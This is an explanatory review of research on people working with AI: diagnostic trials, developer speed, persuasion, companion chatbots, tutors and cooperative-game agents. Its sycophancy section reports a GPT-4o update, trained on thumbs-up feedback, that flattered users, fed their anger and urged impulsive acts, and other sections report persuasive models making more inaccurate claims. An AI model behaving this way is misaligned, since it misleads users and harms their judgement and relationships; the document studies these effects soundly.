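Whether a person and an AI system gain from working together depends on what the person does when they disagree. Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a system answers 85. Both are right on 60 questions, only the person on 10, only the system on 25, and neither on 5. The person answers first, then sees the system's answer and decides whether to switch. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer when the system has the right one. Over-reliance means giving up a right answer for the system's wrong one.

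| How the person handles disagreements | Switches when only the system is right (25 questions) | Keeps own answer when only the person is right (10 questions) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always switches | 100% | 0% | 85 |
| Switches 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 40% | 79 |
| Has some idea who is right | 65% | 65% | about 83 |
| Usually knows who is right | 80% | 80% | 88 |

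Someone who switches at random ends up between the two solo scores. To beat the system, the person has to correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. If they judge disagreements equally well whether they or the system is right, they must choose correctly more than 71% of the time (25/35). A person with "some idea who is right" scores 13 points higher than when working alone, but 2 points lower than if they had copied the system.

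As the system improves, the person has to choose between its answers and their own more accurately for the pair to beat the system alone. If only the system were right on 30 questions and only the person on 5, the person would have to choose correctly more than 86% of the time (30/35). This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. A person who knows less than the system is also likely to be worse at spotting its mistakes.

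### Doctors with AI advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so uplift (the gain over doctors without GPT-4) was about +2 points and synergy (the gain over the better of doctors or GPT-4 alone) was about −16.

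The scoring may have exaggerated the model's lead. Graders gave points for the diagnosis itself, for findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis, and for suggested next steps. A model can fill in every part of the form in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may answer some parts only briefly. The researchers had also refined their own prompt for the solo runs, whereas the doctors wrote theirs unaided, and five of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 had never used it before.

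In later trials, AI helped clinicians more, but clinicians with AI still didn't clearly outperform AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a custom version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The larger improvement than in the earlier trial suggests that making disagreements explicit helps, though the AI and the cases also differed.

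*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 46 doctors answered 16 dermatology questions each. After answering, the doctors saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that cites passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. The trial recorded how they handled each disagreement with CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The trial's counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time.

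CORA was right and the doctor wrong on 171 of the 736 answers. The doctors switched in 110 of these cases and kept their wrong answer in 61. On 48 answers, the doctor was right and CORA wrong, and the doctors kept 31 of their right answers and gave up 17. Under-reliance therefore cost more than three times as many right answers as over-reliance. (The doctors spoiled 23 right answers in total, so in the other 6 cases they apparently moved away from a right answer that CORA shared.)

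In both kinds of disagreement, the doctors chose correctly about 64% of the time. This was clearly better than switching at random, but they would have needed about 78% (171/219) to beat CORA. If they had copied all of its answers, they would have got 36 more questions right. A doctor who could always tell which answer was right would have reached 94%, so a real gain over CORA was possible.

Doctors were more likely to give up their own answer when they thought CORA's citations supported its answer, whether or not CORA was right. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, doctors switched 76.9% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer, and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they saw support in the citations, and in 23 of 25 if they saw none. A cited passage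 can be about the right disease and still lack the evidence needed to answer the question.

This second comparison rests on only 48 answers, and the researchers didn't randomize which answers appeared well supported. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some who were already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so the doctors might have corrected some mistakes anyway.

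Overall, the 2026 evidence on doctors using AI is more favorable than the first trial suggested. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), this year's meta-analyses show doctors with AI beating doctors without it on several measures of diagnosis, although the gains vary widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Some of the variation seems to come from how the AI's advice is presented. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format had a large effect. A standard answer raised doctors' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

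### Learning when to trust the system

In most of these experiments, people never find out whether the AI was right, so they have little chance to learn when to trust it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, analysis updated August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

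Synergy averaged −0.17 standard deviations without such feedback and +0.12 with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers. In those studies, synergy was clearly negative without feedback, at −0.31, and about +0.30 with it, though the positive estimate comes from only 24 results and the true value could plausibly be below zero. A likely reason is that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, until people have seen enough outcomes to know which explanations to believe. The citations in the dermatology trial could have had the same effect.

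None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues also found, in three studies with data on individual cases, that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. This matters for medicine, where a doctor may wait weeks to learn the true diagnosis or never learn it.

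### Software developers

Even someone who judges an AI's work well can lose time doing it. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster. Because they did worse with AI than alone, synergy was also negative, regardless of how well the AI would have done by itself.

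That result is now mostly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no effect or a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours instead of 20. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger. Lower pay may have made the problem worse. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was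 busy, so it was unclear how many hours a task had taken.

In a later survey from May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027 (METR, 2026). These are estimates of value, which can rise without any task taking less time, and the first trial gives reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity. METR's own staff, who know that trial well, gave the lowest estimates of any group METR studied.

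## Effects on the person: agreement, persuasion, dependence and learning

Researchers can't tell from a month of a chatbot's replies whether the user ended up lonelier or better at algebra. The same reply may persuade one reader but not another. Opinions, moods and skills also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers need to compare users with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. Asking users whether they liked the conversation is much easier, but OpenAI made a mistake in April 2025 by relying on that kind of feedback.

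### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

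OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favor agreeable replies. This signal and the update's other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

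Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who had talked with the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

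The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn better ratings. A model trained this way will tend to do well on such a test even if it has become worse in other ways.

A static benchmark could have caught the flattery without live users, because it is visible in the text, but a tester would have had to be looking for it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release. Neither account includes measurements of how the sycophantic replies affected the people who read them.

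Experiments on sycophancy with participants have measured some of those effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic replies about a conflict felt more in the right (by 1.08 points on the study's rating scale) and less inclined to repair the relationship (by 0.53 points). They also rated the replies as better and said they were more likely to use the AI again. These are intentions rather than actions, but they illustrate OpenAI's problem, because a company that compared the two versions by user satisfaction would have picked the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to repair the relationship.

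### Persuasion in conversation

Persuasion is easier to measure than most effects on people, because researchers can ask for someone's opinion just before and just after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations averaged nine minutes. GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points compared with a control group, depending on the version.

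Some participants read a persuasive 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to one. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A test with fixed messages would therefore measure much of a model's persuasiveness, but it would still need people to read them.

Training and instructions affected how persuasive the models were more than personal data did, although many people had feared the use of personal data. Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point. The average effect was 8.3 points when the models were simply told to be persuasive, and 10.6 when they were told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

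The methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a subset of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use information and 78% when it had other instructions. That version was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

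This doesn't show that false claims are what persuade people. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation is that a model that makes more claims runs out of good ones.

A newer set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and professional canvassers. They could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

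| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

AI was also more persuasive than human canvassers when money was at stake. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser about the charity Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

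The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

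Counting the claims in a model's output requires no participants, so this is a rare case in which the output alone predicts its effect on people. However, discovering this relationship took thousands of participants, and it may not hold for other outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with a lot of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

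Most of the persuasion wore off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again five to ten months later. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Measuring only at the end of the conversation would have overstated the AI's lasting effect about sevenfold. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

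A lasting shift of two points from one 14-minute conversation could still matter in a close election. But the participants were paid, and few people would argue about policy with a chatbot for that long in their spare time. On the other hand, many people talk to chatbots every day, and it is hard to infer the effect of repeated conversations from a single one.

### Weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran an early randomized trial of repeated use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

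The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk, so the randomization can't show whether longer use caused these outcomes. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but people who were having a bad month may also have talked to ChatGPT more.

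The randomized differences were small. After adjusting for daily use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4). If that extra time makes people more dependent, the adjustment hides that part of the voice's effect.

Loneliness also fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday might explain the drop. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the instructions required. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the people clinicians worry about most, who may talk to a companion for hours.

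*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that varied the model's behaviour directly. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adding different amounts of a single pattern to the model's internal activity. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in building a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

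Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6.0 points on average) and, after the month, more interest in future AI companionship (by 5.8 points). Both effects were largest for moderately warm versions. In the researchers' comparison of 100 models, the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than those versions.

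The warm versions would have looked better in a one-session test than they did after a month. Kirk and colleagues note that developers usually train models on this kind of early preference. OpenAI's thumbs-up buttons also record immediate reactions.

It is less clear whether the attachment did harm. Over a month, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04), and the margins of error were narrow enough to rule out a large average effect. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). A comparison with 1,506 people who had used the AI only once suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones had no effect, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

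The averages could hide harm to a minority. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. Measurement error would put some people in this group by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional.

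Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to account for the link. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts statistically, but this cannot fully replace the missing answers. A year-long randomized trial would provide stronger evidence, though keeping people in their assigned groups for that long would be hard.

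### Two tutors, two results

Education is a better test of prediction because the outcome is what a person can do afterwards. Two randomized trials of AI mathematics tutors for school students, reported in 2026, had different results.

| Trial | How students got the tutor | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, junior secondary mathematics | Teachers built lessons around it | +0.26 on a test |
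| Tennessee, middle-school remedial mathematics | Available during online practice | +0.06 to +0.08 on a test, over a school year |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the first trial, which covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and wrote opening questions, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher led a discussion at the end. The gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most.

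In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools over two years. Low-performing students used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving them the answer. Their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have added nothing. Students used the tutor infrequently and rarely had a substantial mathematical discussion with it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

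No one could have predicted these results from the underlying models' mathematical ability alone, and knowing how the tutors behaved would not have helped much. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2%, but Khanmigo's designers had also set it up to coach.

The amount of use could explain most of the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Students in the Gemini classrooms used it for about 15 hours on average, and Google and Fab AI estimate a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour. LA School Report says that in a study of a different tutoring program, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to do an hour. Five minutes a week over a 36-week school year is three hours. At the Sierra Leone rate, that would produce a gain of about 0.05 standard deviations, which would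 be hard to detect in most trials.

The students in Sierra Leone used the tutor more because their teachers ran lessons with it, so the trial partly measured the effect of those lessons. The comparison classrooms continued with ordinary teaching. Their teachers had received the same training, but their students didn't get Gemini, the tablets or computers, the work in pairs or the new lesson structure. Good exercises on the same tablets might have produced some of the gain. In Tennessee, the comparison with Khan Academy alone removes most of these other differences, and the apparent benefit of AI almost disappears.

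Chance may also play a part. The confidence interval in Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee result.

Teachers' involvement may matter at universities too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains from tools that instructors designed for their own classes. Some were tutors that withheld final answers, and others generated practice exams or answered questions about the course.

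*StudentBench* (2026) comes closest to isolating the tutor's own ability. It assigned 2,383 people to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor, or no tutoring, and tested them before and after on questions from the GRE, an exam for admission to US graduate schools. Gains with AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent. Everyone in the AI group had a session with the tutor, so the result applies to people who use the tutor, and many students in Tennessee in effect did not. The study also leaves open whether people remember the material a month later.

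### Scoring likely effects from behaviour

Trials like these take weeks or months, and developers release new models faster than that. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) try to provide a faster substitute by scoring models on 809 behaviours rated good or bad for people by experts or in earlier benchmarks. A good behaviour might be encouraging a user to talk to friends, and a bad one claiming to understand the user better than anyone else does.

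The conversations are simulated, with Claude Sonnet 5 playing a teenager or an adult for up to six turns, so no real people take part. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges whether the behaviour occurred. Across 48,540 conversations with ten models, the models showed the good behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the bad ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided the bad behaviours only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis statement and an outline, and by the end the tested model had written an entire essay, which it called "ready to paste in".

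These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the simulated user is told to provoke failures. Reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the conversations they sampled. At least one result also looks like a scoring fault. On a benchmark about interfering with users' planning, all ten models failed every test of avoiding bad behaviour, and the researchers say they need to audit it.

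The automated judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But on the four behaviours that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the behaviour, which makes it hard to know what a correct score would be.

All of these checks test whether a behaviour occurred in a conversation. Nobody has yet checked the scores against what happens to users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their measures as "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". They add that the conversations can't represent slow processes such as growing dependence or the loss of a skill.

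The trials suggest where such a benchmark could help. It tests for excessive flattery, so running it before the GPT-4o update might have given OpenAI a score to weigh against the favorable A/B results. Some experimental evidence also supports including emotional dependence, since Kirk and colleagues found that warmer behaviour increased attachment. But the effects were largest at moderate warmth, which a pass-or-fail score for each behaviour could easily miss. The problem is worse for tutors. Gemini's Guided Learning and Khanmigo should both do well on a test of whether a model coaches students instead of answering for them, but that test would not show that one group of students had a teacher organizing the work and the other mostly ignored the tutor.

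Researchers could begin to validate ImpactBench's scores with data from existing trials. *StudentBench*, for example, measured learning with 13 AI tutors in each section of the exam. They could score the same tutors on ImpactBench's learning measures and see whether people learned more from the tutors with higher scores, although the trial may have had too few participants to detect differences between tutors.

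## Games with a human partner the system has never met

A student can tell a tutor that an explanation made no sense, but partners in a fast shared task often have no time to talk, so each has to guess what the other will do next. Researchers mostly study this problem in cooperative games, where players share one score and a tester can easily swap one partner for another.

A system can learn such a game through self-play, which means practising with copies of itself. Cross-play tests it with partners that trained separately, such as those from another run of the same training program with a different random start. The goal is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a new partner without practising together first. A system can be nearly perfect in self-play and still play very badly with any other partner.

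### A signal that only two players understand

Suppose one player can see whether a card should be played or discarded, and the other holds the card but can't see it. The first player flashes a red or blue light, and the second then plays or discards the card. The team earns 100 points for the right choice and nothing for the wrong one, and the two kinds of card are equally common.

Two copies of a system start by acting at random. If red flashes happen to precede a few successful plays, training makes the sender a little more likely to flash red for playable cards and the receiver a little more likely to play after a red flash. Each change makes the other more rewarding, and soon both copies consistently use red to mean "play". Another training run might by chance produce the opposite code, which works equally well.

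| | Receiver plays on red | Receiver discards on red | Newcomer who guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender flashes red for "play" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Sender flashes red for "discard" | 0 | 100 | 50 |

In self-play, both copies use the same code and always score 100. A separately trained receiver is equally likely to have learned either code, so the average score with new partners is 50, which is chance level. A person who has never seen the code also averages 50. The developer cannot detect this problem from the self-play score.

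Self-play works much better in competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain the difference with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In the competitive game, the system plans for its opponent's best reply, which would give it 3 points, but it gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it aims for an 8-point outcome that depends on its partner, and a human mistake leaves it with 1 point, the worst possible result.

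### Overcooked and a model of human players

Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players run a kitchen. The cooks move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In one kitchen, the cooks easily bump into each other. In another, each can reach only some of the equipment, so neither can serve a soup alone.

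The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept about 16 games per kitchen. They split the recordings into two sets and trained a model on each set to imitate what people did in a given situation. A new agent practiced with one model, and the other took the place of people during testing, much as language models now stand in for chatbot users.

Agents trained through self-play did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the human model. An agent that had practised with a human model did much better with it. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with a human model again scored highest overall. It beat its rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two, but its advantage was smaller than in the simulated games.

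Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people adapted. In the cramped kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept carrying soup out by one route even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. The human model couldn't learn to do this. Here, testing with the human model made the self-play agents look worse than they were with real people.

The simulation may also have made the new agent look better than it was. The agent's practice partner and the test model were trained with the same method on similar recordings, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembled a real person.

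### Other-play and Hanabi

One way to avoid private codes is to make them useless during training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A system trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with itself, but two systems trained separately usually settle on different levers, so their expected score together is 1/9, or about 0.11. They would do better if both chose the tenth lever and scored 0.9.

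J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when strategies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play looks for strategies that maximize J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable in the game. With the nine equal levers relabeled for one partner, choosing any of them produces a match only one time in nine, so training favors the lever that scores 0.9.

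Other-play would also stop the system from relying on the red and blue code. Training would swap the colours for one partner at random, so any colour code would average 50 points. If the sender could also point to the right pile but lose 10 points for doing so, other-play would teach it to point and score 90. A newcomer could match that score immediately.

Hu and colleagues tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and players try to lay out each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. A player can use up a hint to tell a partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Three misplayed cards end the game.

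Systems tend to turn hints into private codes. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play training relabelled the colours at random, separately for each agent in every game, so a code tied to one colour stopped working.

| Training | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
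|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play plus card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction was an extra exercise that trained agents to judge whether their cards were playable. It also improved cross-play considerably, apparently by leading agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

Other-play requires someone to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable. Relabelling the colours also doesn't always prevent agents from using a code that treats all colours alike. For example, one agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

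Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost by misplaying three cards in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

The two agents' scores with people were nearly seven points apart, a larger difference than cross-play would have predicted. This self-play agent was better than the standard ones in the table and had averaged about 21 points with separately trained artificial partners. Other-play agents had averaged about 22 in a somewhat harder test.

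### Practising with varied partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) present fictitious co-play, a method that needs neither recordings of people nor a list of interchangeable parts. The researchers train several systems through self-play from different random starts, so that the systems develop different habits. They save copies from early, middle and late in training to get a mix of clumsy and skilled partners. They then train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these frozen copies.

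Frozen partners can't learn a new private code with the agent, so the agent has to behave in ways that work with all of them or quickly figure out which kind of partner it has. In the red and blue example, half of the receivers would play on red and half would discard, so the agent would do better by pointing.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, compared fictitious co-play with self-play in a ring-shaped kitchen, where cooks get in each other's way if they go round in opposite directions. Self-play agents scored 287 with their own copies and 41 with separately trained partners. Agents trained through fictitious co-play scored lower with their own copies, at 159, but did no worse with separately trained partners, at 166.

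It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from removing private codes. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent may also fail because its partner puts it in an unfamiliar position, for instance by leaving plates on several counters. They trained agents through self-play but started the games from positions that had come up when different agents played together. The agents still practised only with copies of themselves, so they could not agree on a code with anyone else.

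This reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play scores from 61 points to 8 in the kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone. The gap fell from 104 to 44 in another kitchen and from 118 to 71 in the ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar positions and that the game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. That seems right for the first kitchen but too strong for the ring, where 60% of the gap remained and the cooks do have to agree on a direction.

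An AI partner that freezes when a plate is out of place is as useless to a person as one that relies on conventions the person doesn't know. But developers need to know the cause of the failure, because broader training may fix the first problem and not the second. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues found that training a population of agents did not produce high cross-play scores.

### Preference and score

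A good team score doesn't guarantee that the person liked the partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play Hanabi with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, a program that follows handwritten rules. Participants didn't know which was which. Team scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, rating it higher on nearly all of the study's measures of trust, teamwork and how easy the partner was to understand.

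People preferred one agent even though the two scored about the same, which shows that the score left out something they cared about, perhaps being able to make sense of a partner's moves. A tester with only the scores would have called the agents equal. The study doesn't show people choosing a worse partner, but preference alone is not a safe guide either, as the experiments with sycophantic chatbots showed.

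### Three methods tested with people in 2026

Kang and colleagues' own method, state blocking, varies its practice partners more deliberately than fictitious co-play does. It subtracts points from a partner whenever the partner comes close to a chosen situation in the game, such as standing in a particular spot, so the partner has to find another way to do the job. The main agent then trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 316 in cross-play and the next best method scored 175, although the researchers had tuned their method's settings for each kitchen.

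In a test reported in May 2026, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven agents in five kitchens. The state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens, both with these people and with a model trained on recorded games. It also had the fewest collisions per delivered soup and the highest ratings for coordination.

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026), Yang, Jeong and colleagues tested an agent called PIP in a burrito kitchen game where players see only the area around them. PIP keeps an estimate of where its partner has gone and what the partner is likely to do next. The researchers compared it with GAMMA, which practises with computer-generated partners, and GOAT, which looks for generated partners it plays badly with. In the human test, 66 people played one two-minute game with each agent.

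| Agent | Average score with artificial partners | Average score with people | People who ranked it first | Overall rating from people (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | 120 | 476 | 48 | 5.27 |
| GOAT | 81 | 370 | 8 | 3.18 |
| GAMMA | 72 | 356 | 10 | 3.45 |

The scores with artificial partners are averages over four kitchens. Some of those partners were built to avoid certain actions, such as washing plates, which may help explain why scores were higher with people. The three agents ranked in the same order with both kinds of partner, but PIP's lead over GOAT was smaller with people (28%) than with artificial partners (48%).

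People scored slightly more with GOAT than with GAMMA but rated GOAT lower and ranked it first slightly less often. Yang and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence of another case in which people preferred the partner they scored lower with. PIP's lead in both score and preference was much clearer.

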